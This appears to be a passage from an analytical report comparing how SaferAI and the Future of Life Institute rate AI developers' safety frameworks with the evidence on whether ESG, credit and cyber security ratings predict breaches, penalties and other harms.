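Nobody has measured the rater effect among raters of AI developers. According to Stelling and colleagues, one SaferAI researcher first scored three of the four dimensions for every company and another scored governance, which should limit any halo. Google DeepMind's scores are consistent with this, ranging from 27% on risk treatment to 11% on governance, where it falls below xAI. The Future of Life Institute also assigns reviewers by domain, but its grades are more uniform. In its last two editions, no company ranked below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind beat any of them in any of the six domains. A halo could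 explain this, but so could those three companies being better in every domain. The individual reviewers' grades would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

This uniformity helps explain why weights matter so little. In Summer 2026 the top three developers scored higher than all the others in every domain, so no choice of domain weights could have put Meta above Google DeepMind.

### What AI raters count

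Raters of AI developers differ more in what they count than most ESG raters do. SaferAI assesses only safety frameworks, although its first ratings, in 2024, also covered research papers and the documents released with new models. The Future of Life Institute covers frameworks in one of its six domains. In the others, it counts whether a company supplies AI to the military and whether it has endorsed an October 2025 public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable.

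People who care equally about safety could disagree about both indicators. Some would see a company's refusal to endorse a ban as evidence that it takes the risk lightly, while others think the ban is a mistake. Better measurement would not settle that disagreement. But neither indicator can change the total much. If a reviewer weighted all indicators in a domain equally, raising one of them from an F to an A would add about 0.07 of a grade point, which is only enough to swap two companies that are nearly level, as Meta and xAI were in Winter 2025. The effect may also be uneven, since the institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although several of its rivals are also pursuing defence work.

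SaferAI's and the institute's rankings agree no more closely when the comparison is limited roughly to what both assess. The institute's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators, so comparing its grades with SaferAI's totals removes most of the difference in scope. For the five companies both rate, the rank correlation between the two was 0.58 in Winter 2025 and 0.9 in Summer 2026, compared with 0.7 and 0.9 when the institute's overall scores are used instead. This is weak evidence that scope is not the main source of their disagreement, because there are only five companies and the letter grades produce ties, but it fits the ESG finding that raters still disagree within the categories they share.

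### Meta and Google DeepMind

The clearest case is a pair of companies that the two raters put in opposite orders.

| Rating of the safety framework | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, risk identification | 22% | 23% |
| SaferAI, risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 27% |
| SaferAI, risk treatment | 27% | 20% |
| SaferAI, risk governance | 11% | 15% |
| SaferAI, total | 20% | 21% |
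| AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | C+ | D+ |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | C | C- |

The raters may have read different documents. By Summer 2026, Google DeepMind and Meta had both revised their policies. The Future of Life Institute graded version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated 17 April 2026, and a second version of Meta's, dated 7 April. SaferAI had finished before then. It probably used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, because METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists that version alongside the same version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored.

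The updates cannot have caused the reversal, however, because it already appeared in the Winter 2025 grades, for which the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November, before the updates. The reversal also preceded the change of reviewers. A C+ runs from 2.3 to just under 2.7 on the institute's scale and a D+ from 1.3 to just under 1.7, so Google DeepMind led by more than 0.6 of a grade point in Winter 2025, compared with less than 0.6 in Summer 2026. The new versions and the change of reviewers may each have helped to narrow the gap.

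Different weights could explain the disagreement. SaferAI fixes its weights, while the institute lets each reviewer decide. On SaferAI's scores, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta if risk treatment counted for slightly more than a third of the total instead of a quarter. A reviewer could easily think that weight reasonable, since risk treatment covers the measures meant to prevent harm. A modest change in weights can reverse the order of two companies that are one point apart, even if weights matter little on average.

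But this doesn't explain the Winter 2025 grades as a whole, in which Google DeepMind got the same C+ as Anthropic and OpenAI, well above Meta. OpenAI scores at least seven points higher than Google DeepMind on each of SaferAI's four dimensions. Even a reviewer who used SaferAI's scores and counted only risk treatment would place Google DeepMind closer to Meta than to OpenAI. The institute's reviewers must have judged the frameworks themselves differently than SaferAI did, unless the weights of criteria within each dimension made a very large difference.

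Stelling and colleagues say that Meta commits more explicitly to modelling risks and in more detail to monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They also point out that other raters use broader indicators, such as research output and model cards. Those broader indicators help explain the institute's overall grade and AI Lab Watch's ratings. They explain the Safety Frameworks domain much less well, because there the institute is also grading published frameworks on SaferAI's indicators. The difference in wording is more relevant in that domain, and it concerns how raters measure the frameworks.

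SaferAI gave credit for commitments on paper, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers seem, from their comments, to have asked whether the commitments were any good. In Winter 2025 the institute credited Meta with the only thresholds defined by outcomes, but objected that its trigger for protective measures was set too high. SaferAI's criteria test only whether a threshold exists, so its scores cannot reflect this problem. The two raters still noticed many of the same things. In Summer 2026 the institute's reviewers faulted Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risks but again praised its threat modelling, as SaferAI does. They also criticised Google DeepMind for unclear decision-making authority, which matches its low SaferAI score for governance.

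Neither reading is a mistake. SaferAI's is easier to check, and the institute's is closer to what a buyer wants to know, if the reviewers' judgement is sound. Nobody can fully work out how much each difference contributes to the disagreement between these raters, because the institute publishes a single letter per domain, with no scores for the indicators inside it, and nine companies are far too few to estimate the weights by regression.

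### Why more disclosure may not bring raters together

Raters may disagree more once developers publish more, although many people hope for the opposite. The best evidence comes from ESG ratings. *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that raters disagree more about firms that disclose more. The result held for the same firms over time and for firms that new laws had forced to disclose, so it is less likely that raters disagree simply because firms that disclose a lot are more complicated to rate. The raters also disagreed more about outcomes than about policies, and disclosure widened the disagreement about outcomes in particular.

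Raters tend to agree about a firm that publishes nothing, because most of them make the same assumption and usually give it a low score. If the firm publishes sixty pages, they have to interpret them, and their interpretations can differ. DeepSeek has no framework and got an F for that domain in both editions of the index, and a rater using SaferAI's scale would have to give it zero. Raters differ on the detailed frameworks that Meta and Google DeepMind have published.

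Raters can disagree even about plain facts that companies disclose. Berg and colleagues found a correlation between raters of 0.92 on whether a firm belonged to the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for companies, but only 0.59 on whether the same person was both chief executive and chair, which anyone can look up. In the 2020 version, they report correlations of 0.30 for health and safety and 0.04 for taxes.

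AI developers will probably disclose more. California already requires large developers to publish a framework, as Stelling and colleagues note. If the ESG pattern holds, raters will then agree less about companies that used to be silent, and they may disagree most about incidents, which are outcomes. That would not mean transparency had failed. Two raters who both give a silent company an F agree only because neither knows anything about it, whereas if they disagree about a published threshold, outsiders can at least examine the threshold.

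### Standard indicators or a variety of views

There are two broad positions on how to respond to this disagreement, and one is to standardise. Berg and colleagues argued for standard indicators and measurement procedures in an early version of their ESG paper, from 2019, according to a summary of their work. Part of the case for this is that a firm has less reason to improve when it receives contradictory signals. Meta, for example, could fairly ask whether to imitate Google DeepMind's framework, based on the institute's grades, or keep its own, based on SaferAI's. There is also some evidence that standardising works, since the correlations between ESG ratings rose when Berg and colleagues rebuilt them with the same scope and weights for every rater.

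Others would keep the variety of ratings, because people mean different things by good conduct. A hospital and a defence ministry, for example, have no reason to want ratings with the same scope. In a later summary, Berg and colleagues come closer to this view. They favour standard disclosure by firms but warn that regulating how raters interpret those disclosures may hinder innovation. They also expect the ratings to keep diverging, because ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome.

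The two positions are partly compatible, because their strongest arguments concern different sources of divergence. Berg and colleagues regard differences in scope and weight as legitimate, and perhaps desirable, since users have different priorities. They object to differences in measurement because they think ratings should rest on observations that someone can check. They propose a compromise in which firms disclose in a common format and raters map their data to a common list of categories but keep their own methods.

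The argument for standardising measurement itself seems weaker for AI developers than for ESG. It makes sense for raters to agree on how to count carbon emissions because they know what they want to count, but nobody yet knows which features of a safety framework reduce harm. If every rater adopted SaferAI's checklist, they would agree much more about Meta and Google DeepMind, but they would all miss a threshold that was set too high. Keeping different methods for now also makes it possible to find out later which one forecasts incidents best.

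A common list of categories does not have this drawback. It would let a buyer see whether two raters differ over a developer's security or over its military contracts, and look into that point. SaferAI's published scores would already fit such a list. The Future of Life Institute would have to publish grades for each indicator, but it could publish averages without revealing any individual reviewer's grades.

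## Do cyber security scores predict breaches?

Several companies sell scores of how well other organisations protect their computer systems, and the buyers are in much the same position as someone choosing an AI developer. Researchers have compared such scores with the incidents that thousands of organisations later had. Organisations with the worst scores seem to have breaches several times as often as those with the best. But a bad score doesn't reliably predict whether a particular firm will have a breach in the next year, and most of the studies have ties to companies that sell the scores.

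### What a test of prediction needs

A convincing test needs a score set before the incidents happened, a record of incidents kept by someone other than the rater, a comparison group of organisations without incidents, and a control for their size.

A breach can itself lower a score, so a low score recorded after hackers have got in may only be a sign of that breach, not a prediction of it. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) compares detection to diagnosing a patient who may already be ill, and prediction to forecasting whether a healthy person will fall ill.

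A list of breached firms with poor scores can't show that the scores predict breaches unless those firms are compared with firms that weren't breached. If 60% of breached firms had a grade of D or worse, but so did 60% of all other firms, the grade would be useless for predicting breaches.

*Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* reports that American hospitals that had suffered a breach held assets of $685 million on average, against $254 million for those that never had. They also spent almost three times as much on information technology equipment and almost four times as much on technology staff. Large hospitals are probably breached more often because they have more records worth stealing and more machines to attack, not because they spend more on computers. Any score that tended to be lower for large organisations would therefore seem to predict breaches, even if it didn't measure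 security.

A score is also easier to test if the rater states what it forecasts and over what period. FICO, the American credit scoring company, did so for its Cyber Risk Score, which Krebs on Security (2018) described as an attempt to measure an organisation's chances of a data breach in the next 12 months. Anyone with the scores and a list of breaches can check such a forecast.

### How outsiders score a network

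The scoring companies don't need access to an organisation's internal systems. SecurityScorecard's *The Evolution of CyberSecurity Risk Ratings* (2020) divides the work into three steps: collecting data from the internet, attributing each digital asset to an organisation, and using the data to judge that organisation's security.

*Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) explains how BitSight, a rival of SecurityScorecard, does this. For each organisation, a researcher finds the main website and any subsidiaries, then searches internet registries for the blocks of addresses that belong to them. A second researcher checks the result. By 2015 BitSight had matched 1.8 billion addresses to organisations, or 42% of all IPv4 addresses. About once a month, automated scans try to connect to these addresses and record faults such as outdated encryption.

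To find infected computers, analysts take apart a piece of malware, work out which web addresses it will contact for instructions, and register some of those addresses themselves. Infected machines then connect to the analysts' servers, and the analysts can see which organisation's network each machine belongs to.

The next step is to turn the measurements into a score. SecurityScorecard takes more than 200 types of measurement, according to Sohval (2024), in *Applying Machine Learning to Optimize the Correlation of SecurityScorecard Scores*. Large networks have more faults simply because they have more machines. For each type of fault, the company therefore compares an organisation's count, x, with the average μ and standard deviation σ for networks of about the same size:

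z = (x − μ) / σ

The total is a weighted sum of these z-scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100 and converted to a grade from A to F. BitSight's scores run from 250 to 900. Higher is better in both systems.

Attributing computers to organisations can go wrong, especially when the organisations rent them. When hackers defaced the website of the city of Mansfield, Ohio, Liu and colleagues traced the site to Linode, a hosting company with many other customers. They couldn't separate the city's machines from the rest, so they counted Linode's whole network as the victim.

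The scans also miss a great deal. *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management* (Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues, 2021) contrasts them with intrusive methods such as audits, reviews of system logs and penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. The problems that scans do find are often symptoms rather than causes. Edwards and colleagues say that an expired security certificate is unlikely to cause an infection, but an organisation that lets its certificates expire may be careless about other things too.

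### Tests by academic researchers

Liu and colleagues built their own model instead of testing a commercial score. They gave it 258 features of each network. Five were types of misconfiguration, one was the network's size, and 180 were daily counts, over 60 days, of addresses blacklisted for spam, phishing or scanning other networks. The remaining 72 summarised how those counts changed over time, for example how long they stayed high. The outcomes were more than 1,000 incidents between August 2013 and December 2014, drawn from three public databases.

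They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the earlier incidents and tested it on the later ones. It flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and 10% of the others. In the largest of the three databases, it did about as well for incidents that happened up to a year after the measurements.

Liu and colleagues split the data by date, which makes this a real forecast, but their comparison group is less satisfactory. They drew it at random from 2.9 million networks, many of them presumably tiny, while the victims were organisations whose incidents somebody had thought worth recording. Telling those two groups apart is easier than predicting which of two similar companies will have a breach. Many of the incidents were also milder than a data breach, such as defaced websites. The result also depended on the algorithm. On the largest database,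 a different standard method flagged only about 70% of victims while wrongly flagging 25% of the others.

Edwards and colleagues had much more data, on 36,982 organisations in 2015, but they did not test whether scores predict breaches. They compared security faults with infections in the same year by botnet malware, which lets criminals control a computer remotely. Among organisations with infections, the rank correlation between infections per employee and peer-to-peer file sharing per employee was 0.73. For the other faults, such as certificate errors and risky services, the absolute value of the correlation was between 0.14 and 0.18.

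Edwards and colleagues calculate from their regression that organisations with file sharing have 318 times as many infections per employee as those without, other things being equal. In their equation, that ratio applies to an organisation that shares one file per employee, but nine in ten of the organisations with any file sharing had fewer than 0.02 files per employee. At 0.02, the equation gives a ratio of about 12, which is still large. Dividing both infections and shared files by the number of employees may inflate the ratio, because universities and telecoms companies have many more computers on their networks than staff. Edwards and colleagues checked for this and found a similar pattern in every industry.

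The best test of a commercial score concerns American hospitals, which must report any breach of health data that affects more than 500 people. Choi and Johnson (2021), in *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*, matched 257 hospitals that had a breach between 2014 and 2019 with 331 that had none but were similar in size, finances, ownership and teaching status. To make sure that BitSight's scores came from before each breach, they used the score from the month before the breach for the month of the breach and the year after it.

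Each extra point on BitSight's scale was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach (p = 0.015). Over 100 points, this compounds to about 45% lower odds (0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55).

Choi and Johnson's regression compares each hospital with itself in other years, so fixed characteristics such as ownership can't distort the result. Hospitals without a breach contribute nothing to the estimate because their outcome never changes, so the careful matching matters less than it seems. Reverse causation is also possible. A hospital that tightened its security after a breach would have higher scores in the years without a breach that followed. In the regression, this would look like evidence that low scores precede breaches. Holding the score fixed for a year reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

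### Tests by the companies that sell scores

BitSight compared the scores of 27,458 companies with 2,671 breaches over two years, using breach records from the insurance consultancy Advisen. Companies with a score of 400 or lower were five times as likely to have had a publicly disclosed breach as those with 700 or higher. BitSight doesn't mention controlling for company size or say whether the scores were from before or after the breaches.

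The largest sample comes from Marsh McLennan, an insurance broking and consulting group, which compared BitSight's data on 365,000 organisations with its own records of incidents and insurance claims. Intelligent Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings* (2022) reports that the overall score and 13 of its components correlated with incidents, including how quickly an organisation fixes known weaknesses. But it gives no effect sizes, and in a sample this large even a correlation too weak to be useful to a buyer can be highly statistically significant. A correlation of only 0.01, for example, would be about six standard errors from zero.

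SecurityScorecard has published the most detail. Sohval (2022) covered 99,076 organisations and 2,228 breaches from 2017 to 2019. At the time, the score was a weighted average of ten factors, with weights that the company's experts had set before 2017. With those weights, organisations with an F were 5.6 times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as those with an A. Sohval then adjusted the weights to fit the breaches, which raised the ratio to 7.7 ± 0.9.

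That margin is too narrow. It comes from 100 random draws of organisations without a breach, but every draw used the same breaches, so it leaves out the uncertainty about the breaches. Sohval also scored the two groups differently, averaging eight weeks of scores for breached organisations and three years for the others. A three-year average is less likely to be very high or very low, so this probably inflates the share of breached organisations among both the Fs and the As. It could raise or lower the ratio between the two shares.

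In the 2024 paper, Sohval used 16,583 breaches and an equal number of organisations without one, matched by network size. He weighted each type of measurement by how strongly it correlated with breaches, and the ratio between F and A rose to 13.8. He left out breaches due to stolen laptops, theft by employees and accidental disclosure. This is reasonable for a test of network security, but a lost laptop can also expose customers' records, and Choi and Johnson note that many reported hospital breaches come from human error of this kind.

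The table compares the studies.

| Study | Sample | Main result | Control for size | Funding and ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Over 1,000 incidents; random sample of other networks | Flags 90% of victims and 10% of others | Size is an input to the model | US government grants; two authors also at QuadMetrics, a company |
| Edwards and colleagues | 36,982 organisations | Correlation of 0.73 between file sharing and infections | Rates per employee | BitSight data; one author worked there |
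| Choi and Johnson | 588 hospitals over six years | 0.6% lower odds of a breach per point | Matching; each hospital compared with itself | No BitSight funding, but BitSight data; one author holds options in the company |
| BitSight | 27,458 companies | Five times the risk at 400 or below | None mentioned | BitSight's own study |
| Marsh McLennan | 365,000 organisations | 14 measures correlate with incidents | None reported | Joint study with BitSight |
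| Sohval, 2022 | 99,076 organisations | F has 5.6 times the risk of A, or 7.7 after tuning | Equal samples of small, medium and large networks without breaches | SecurityScorecard's own study |
| Sohval, 2024 | 16,583 breaches and as many controls | F has 13.8 times the risk of A | Matching by network size | SecurityScorecard's own study |

Two further reports reach similar conclusions. IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets* concludes that BitSight's scores can predict breaches. SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings*, based on work with Marsh McLennan, names seven factors that can predict them. Neither report adds much independent evidence; the second came from a joint team that included Sohval.

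### Why most flagged firms have no breach

Even if a model flags 90% of the firms that will have a breach and only 10% of the others, whether it is accurate enough for choosing suppliers depends on the base rate, the share of all firms that have a breach in a given period.

Suppose that 2% of firms have a breach each year, and a buyer applies the model to 10,000 firms. Of the 200 firms that will have a breach, it flags 180. Of the 9,800 that won't, it flags 980. The buyer now has a list of 1,160 firms, and only 180 of them, or 15.5%, will have a breach. In general, if p is the base rate, T the share of victims that the model flags and F the share of other firms that it flags, then

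share of flagged firms with a breach = pT / [pT + (1 − p)F]

The 2% breach rate is a realistic assumption. In *Beyond the click*, a study of tracking software on hospital websites, 3% of hospital-years had a reported breach, which would raise the share from 15.5% to 22%. The share may be lower across all industries. Sohval's 2,228 breaches among 99,076 organisations over three years come to about 0.75% a year, which would reduce the share to 6%.

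Liu and colleagues report that, with a stricter threshold, their model could flag 88% of victims while wrongly flagging only 4% of other firms. If 2% of all firms have a breach, 31% of flagged firms would have one, twice the share at the earlier threshold. When breaches are rare, reducing false alarms raises this share much more than catching a few more victims does.

A list on which five firms in six are false alarms can still be useful. Only 20 of the 8,840 unflagged firms (0.23%) will have a breach, so a flagged firm is nearly 70 times as likely to have one. A buyer can tolerate 980 false alarms if it only uses the list to decide which suppliers to question more closely, but if it drops every supplier on the list, most of the suppliers it drops would not have had a breach.

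Overall accuracy, the share of firms that a model classifies correctly, does not reveal this problem. Liu and colleagues point out that a model that never flagged any firm would be right more than 99% of the time on their data.

### Relative risk, ranking and calibration

The studies report their results using different measures, and a score can do well on one and badly on another. The vendors prefer relative risk, which is the breach rate in one group divided by the rate in another. BitSight's figure of five times and SecurityScorecard's figure of 13.8 times are both relative risks, and both compare only the groups with the best and worst scores.

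Ranking ability is the probability that a firm picked at random from all those that had a breach had a worse score than one picked at random from all those that didn't, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The 90% and 10% that Liu and colleagues report imply a ranking ability of at least about 0.9, if their results follow the usual smooth curve.

A large relative risk can go with poor ranking ability. Suppose that a rater grades 10,000 invented firms as follows.

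| Grade | Firms | Share with a breach | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 1% | 50 |
| B to D | 4,500 | 2% | 90 |
| F | 500 | 5% | 25 |

Firms with an F have five times the risk of firms with an A, the same ratio that BitSight reports for its extremes. But ranking ability is only 0.62, and a buyer that refused to deal with F-rated firms would avoid 25 of the 165 breaches. Twice as many happen at A-rated firms, because there are so many of them. BitSight's ratio therefore doesn't show whether its score ranks firms well or about as badly as this one.

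A score is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often breaches occur. For example, about 10% of the firms given a 10% chance of a breach should have one. A buyer needs calibrated probabilities to decide how much extra a safer supplier is worth. If one supplier is five times as likely to be breached as another, the difference hardly matters for a small contract when the chances are 0.5% and 0.1%, but it may matter a lot when they are 25% and 5%.

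Calibration is the weakest part of the evidence. Liu and colleagues' model gives each organisation what they call a risk probability, between 0 and 1. Home Depot, the American retailer that lost millions of customers' card details in 2014, got 0.85. But Liu and colleagues trained the model on roughly equal numbers of victims and non-victims, so 0.85 doesn't mean an 85% chance of an incident. Even if the score were right for a sample split evenly between the two, a base rate of 2% would reduce the chance to about 10% (odds of 0.85 to 0.15, multiplied by odds of 2 to 98).

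Choi and Johnson's probabilities have a similar problem. They put the chance of a breach in a given year at 49% for a hospital with a BitSight score of 300 and 38% for one with a score of 400. Their 95% interval for the second figure runs from 2.5% to 74%, and their abstract gives a different range, from 14% to 33%. None of these can be the chance for hospitals in general, because Choi and Johnson deliberately chose hospitals with breaches. Breaches make up about 7% of the hospital-years in their sample, while the 257 breaches over six years among the roughly 4,800 hospitals they started from come to about 0.9% a year. Their method also removes each hospital's own level of risk, so it can't produce absolute probabilities without a further assumption. These problems don't affect their estimate of how the odds change with the score.

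### How much of the link could be spurious

Network size, rather than security, probably explains part of the results. When Liu and colleagues tested each group of features separately, the five misconfigurations predicted incidents less well than network size alone did. The blacklist data also partly reflect size, because most of those features count addresses, and larger networks have more addresses. So we can't use the 90% and 10% to measure how much security matters.

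However, size can't easily explain the later results. Sohval's 2024 study matched organisations by network size and still found a large difference between grades, and Choi and Johnson found a link within the same hospital over time.

Differences in reporting are harder to deal with. Two organisations with equally large networks may have different legal duties to disclose a breach, and Liu and colleagues believe that organisations greatly under-report incidents. If careless organisations never notice that hackers have got in, they will be counted as having no breaches, and the score will look less accurate than it is. But if low scores are common in industries that must disclose breaches, the score will seem to predict breaches when it is partly predicting disclosure. Studying one industry under one reporting rule, as Choi and Johnson did, avoids much of this problem.

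BitSight's score takes past breaches into account, much as the Future of Life Institute's index counts past incidents. If a firm gets a low score because of one breach and then has another, the score predicted the second breach correctly, but a buyer could have made the same forecast from news reports of the first. Choi and Johnson avoid most of this problem by holding the score fixed for a year after a breach, but BitSight's own study may not have dealt with it at all. SecurityScorecard has a related problem, because nobody knows exactly when most breaches began. Sohval estimated the date and averaged scores from four weeks before to four weeks after it, so some of the scores must come from after the break-in.

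Who funded the studies also matters. Scoring companies have an interest in the result, and one that found no link between its scores and breaches would have little reason to publish. None of the studies in the table reports an overall null result. The closest is Edwards and colleagues' finding that organisations with infections had slightly fewer encryption configuration errors than those without, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

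Vendors also oversell the studies they have. Edwards and colleagues tested individual faults rather than security ratings, and their main outcome was botnet infections. They also looked briefly at breaches and found that organisations with breaches were more likely to have file sharing or infections, but they called this preliminary. *Research Paper Validates Security Ratings' Correlation to Likelihood of Breach*, which Campanelli wrote for BitSight, nevertheless presents their work as research that links security ratings with breaches.

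Still, the vendors hold the historical scores, so it is hard to do a study without their help. The hospital study is a reasonable compromise because the breach records came from the US government and BitSight provided no money, although Johnson's options in BitSight are still a conflict of interest.

The objection about tuning applies mainly to SecurityScorecard. If a company chooses weights to fit a set of breaches, their fit to those same breaches doesn't test them. So 5.6, though the smallest figure, is better evidence than 7.7 or 13.8, because the experts fixed their weights before the breaches happened. The adjusted weights may well be better. Fitting ten weights to more than 2,000 breaches leaves little room for chance patterns, and Sohval limited how far the weights could move. Using 200 types of measurement leaves more room for such patterns. Fixing the 2024 weights and counting breaches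 after June 2023, when the data end, would settle the matter.

After these corrections, a sizeable link between scores and breaches remains. SecurityScorecard's experts put the breach risk of companies with low scores at 5.6 times that of companies with high scores, and BitSight put it at five times. Choi and Johnson's estimate implies that the odds of a breach are about six times as high at a score of 400 as at 700, if it holds over such a wide range. These numbers don't measure quite the same thing, and their closeness is partly luck. But it would be surprising if companies with the best and worst scores were equally likely to be breached.

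### Different scores for the same firm

Different vendors' scores can forecast breaches without agreeing closely. Keskin and colleagues compared several vendors' assessments of a single university, a very small sample, and found that the results were similar but did not fully agree. In *Cyber security risk selection* (2022), the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re compared vendors' scores across many companies and called them inconsistent and heavily dependent on the scoring method. Gallagher Re therefore combined the scores with details of each company and 18 months of insurance claims.

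As with ESG ratings, the vendors' scores carry some information even though they disagree. A buyer might see the same supplier pass with one vendor and fail with another.

More recent work has moved away from the question of prediction. Forrester's *Cyber Risk Ratings Fade Out; Actionable Intelligence Takes The Spotlight* (2026), by an analyst who reviews these products, reports that customers and vendors now care less about the rating itself than about using the underlying data to reduce risk. This is understandable, because a grade of F gives a supplier's customers reason to worry but doesn't identify what the supplier should fix, such as an unrepaired server.

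### What made these tests possible

All of these studies depend on large numbers of organisations and frequent events. SecurityScorecard kept only organisations with three full years of scores, which excluded more than nine tenths of those it was scoring by 2019, and still had nearly 100,000. Edwards and colleagues recorded more than 650 million infection days in 2015, counting each infected address once per day, so they could study the link with infections in detail. Their evidence on breaches remained preliminary.

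Automatic measurement is just as important. Because most of the scanning is automated, vendors can apply the same method to every organisation and keep a dated record of the results. Sohval could look up an organisation's score from around the time of a breach, even if the breach came to light months later. Scores that depend on a panel's judgement are much harder to reconstruct for a past date.

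These conditions don't hold for ratings of AI developers. The Future of Life Institute now rates nine developers. At the breach rate in SecurityScorecard's 2022 study, nine organisations would have about 0.2 breaches in total over three years.

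## Do ESG and credit ratings predict what happens next?

ESG and credit ratings are a closer comparison for ratings of AI developers than automated cyber security scores are, because they depend much more on analysts' judgement. For decades, companies with lower credit grades have defaulted more often, although the credit agencies also gave their highest grade to mortgage securities that failed in 2007 and 2008. ESG ratings predict later events only weakly.

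### Past harm and signs of good management

Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, tested the environmental ratings issued by KLD, which was the ESG rater academics used most for years. The figures here come from the 2008 working paper, which covers 588 large American companies between 1991 and 2003. KLD gave each company a yes or no on seven "concerns", such as recent fines or hazardous waste, and seven "strengths", such as a strong pollution-prevention programme. The outcomes came from government records of toxic emissions, penalties and major spills.

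The table compares companies of similar size in the same industry and shows how much worse the outcomes were for a company with one more concern. The last column also adjusts for each company's earlier record on the same outcome.

| Outcome | Average company | One more concern | One more concern, given past record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of penalties in a year | $2,040 | 69% higher | 50% higher |
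| Number of penalties in a year | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill in a year | 14.0% | 16.6% | 16.1% |
| Toxic emissions | – | Nearly three times as high | 33% higher |

The penalties and spills happened two years after the rating, so those rows test prediction. The emissions happened in the same year as the rating and only became public two years later, so that row is weaker evidence about prediction.

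Strengths had no significant relation to any of these outcomes. This is partly because the outcomes were all harms, which might not reflect the benefits of a strength such as a useful green product. But a good pollution prevention programme should reduce pollution, and the companies KLD credited with one did not have significantly lower emissions or penalties. Of the two strengths that most directly concerned management, only well-maintained plant and equipment was associated with significantly fewer spills.

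Even the concerns added little to government data on a company's past emissions. Past emissions, together with size, industry and year, explained 83.1% of the variation in emissions. Replacing past emissions with KLD's 14 ratings reduced this to 74.5%, and the two together explained 83.2%. Of the 32 companies with the highest emissions relative to sales, KLD flagged only 53% for substantial emissions.

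Chatterji and colleagues suggest KLD should have given much more weight to past performance. They point to over 100 studies, in fields from medicine to college admissions, in which simple rules based on objective data almost always did better than experts who had the same data and added their own judgement.

### Forecasts are weaker where raters disagree

Serafeim and Yoon (2022), in *Stock price reactions to ESG news*, connected agreement and prediction. They averaged each firm's scores from three raters, MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters, and checked whether the average forecast the tone of later news about the firm's environmental, social and governance conduct. TruValue Labs supplied the news data, using software that scores articles from negative (such as a factory accident) to positive (such as a new environmental scheme). The sample was 31,854 observations between January 2010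 and June 2018, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Useful Are ESG Ratings for Sustainable Investors?* (2021), an account from Yoon's business school.

Serafeim and Yoon divided firms into five groups by average rating, and each group later got better news than the group rated below it. But the link was much weaker when the three raters disagreed widely about a firm. For example, if one firm's scores are 68, 70 and 72 and another's are 40, 70 and 100, both average 70, but the first firm's average predicts its future news better.

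The most likely reason is that scores far apart probably contain large errors, which averaging only partly removes. Another possibility is that some firms are hard to rate because their conduct is mixed or changing, and even a perfect rater would find it hard to forecast their future. The study doesn't separate these explanations, but under either one a buyer should rely less on the average when raters disagree.

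When raters disagree, some of them may still be accurate. MSCI's scores forecast the news best, and they also predicted stock returns where the raters disagreed. Averaging them with two less accurate scores would have hidden some of that information. However, nobody could have known in 2010 to follow MSCI, because Serafeim and Yoon didn't predict which rater would do best and only found out from the results.

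The tone of news coverage is also a fairly imprecise measure of harm. A firm with a good publicity department may get both higher ratings and more favorable articles without behaving any better.

In *Are ESG ratings informative to forecast market risk?*, Boucher, Le Lann and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in how much a firm's share price moves for reasons other than the general market, an outcome that publicity affects less directly. They forecast this volatility for 781 firms with two models, one using ten financial measures and the other adding an ESG rating. They fitted both models to earlier months and compared their errors in later ones.

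They then ranked firms by how closely two raters' scores moved together over time, and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. The table shows how much the overall rating reduced the average squared error of the forecasts in each group. The Asset4 rating is now called Refinitiv.

| Region and rater | Firms on which raters agreed | Firms on which raters disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Sustainalytics | 7.7% | 2.9% |
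| Europe, Asset4 | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| North America, Sustainalytics | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| North America, Asset4 | 2.3% | −0.6% (worse) |
| Asia-Pacific, Sustainalytics | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Asia-Pacific, Asset4 | 2.5% | 0.3% |

In all six comparisons, the rating improved predictions more where the raters agreed. In the Asia-Pacific group where they disagreed, the small improvement came from a link in the wrong direction, with higher ratings going with higher volatility.

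The gains were modest in every region, and outside Europe they were close to zero when all firms were included. Governance scores generally helped least, and in North America they made the forecasts slightly worse. This is discouraging for ratings of AI developers, which mostly measure some form of governance.

### Newer tests, and promises that take years

Boucher and colleagues preferred share prices to incidents partly because raters don't agree on incidents either. The rank correlation between Sustainalytics' and Asset4's incident measures was only 0.43 in Europe and North America and 0.34 in Asia-Pacific. A rating could therefore predict one rater's incident measure fairly well and another's badly.

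Court records are less open to this problem. *The Retrospective and Predictive Effectiveness of ESG Ratings* (2025) compared the scores of a Chinese rater, SynTao Green Finance, with lawsuits involving 300 large Chinese companies from 2016 to 2020. The scores reflected the previous year's lawsuits on four of five measures but forecast the next year's on only three. Each extra point, on a scale of 0 to 100, was associated with about 5.5% fewer court judgments in cases where the company was the defendant. But unlike Chatterji and colleagues, who controlled for earlier penalties, the study didn't control for a company's earlier lawsuits. SynTao gives a lot of weight to negative events, so its scores may largely have reflected lawsuits that had already happened.

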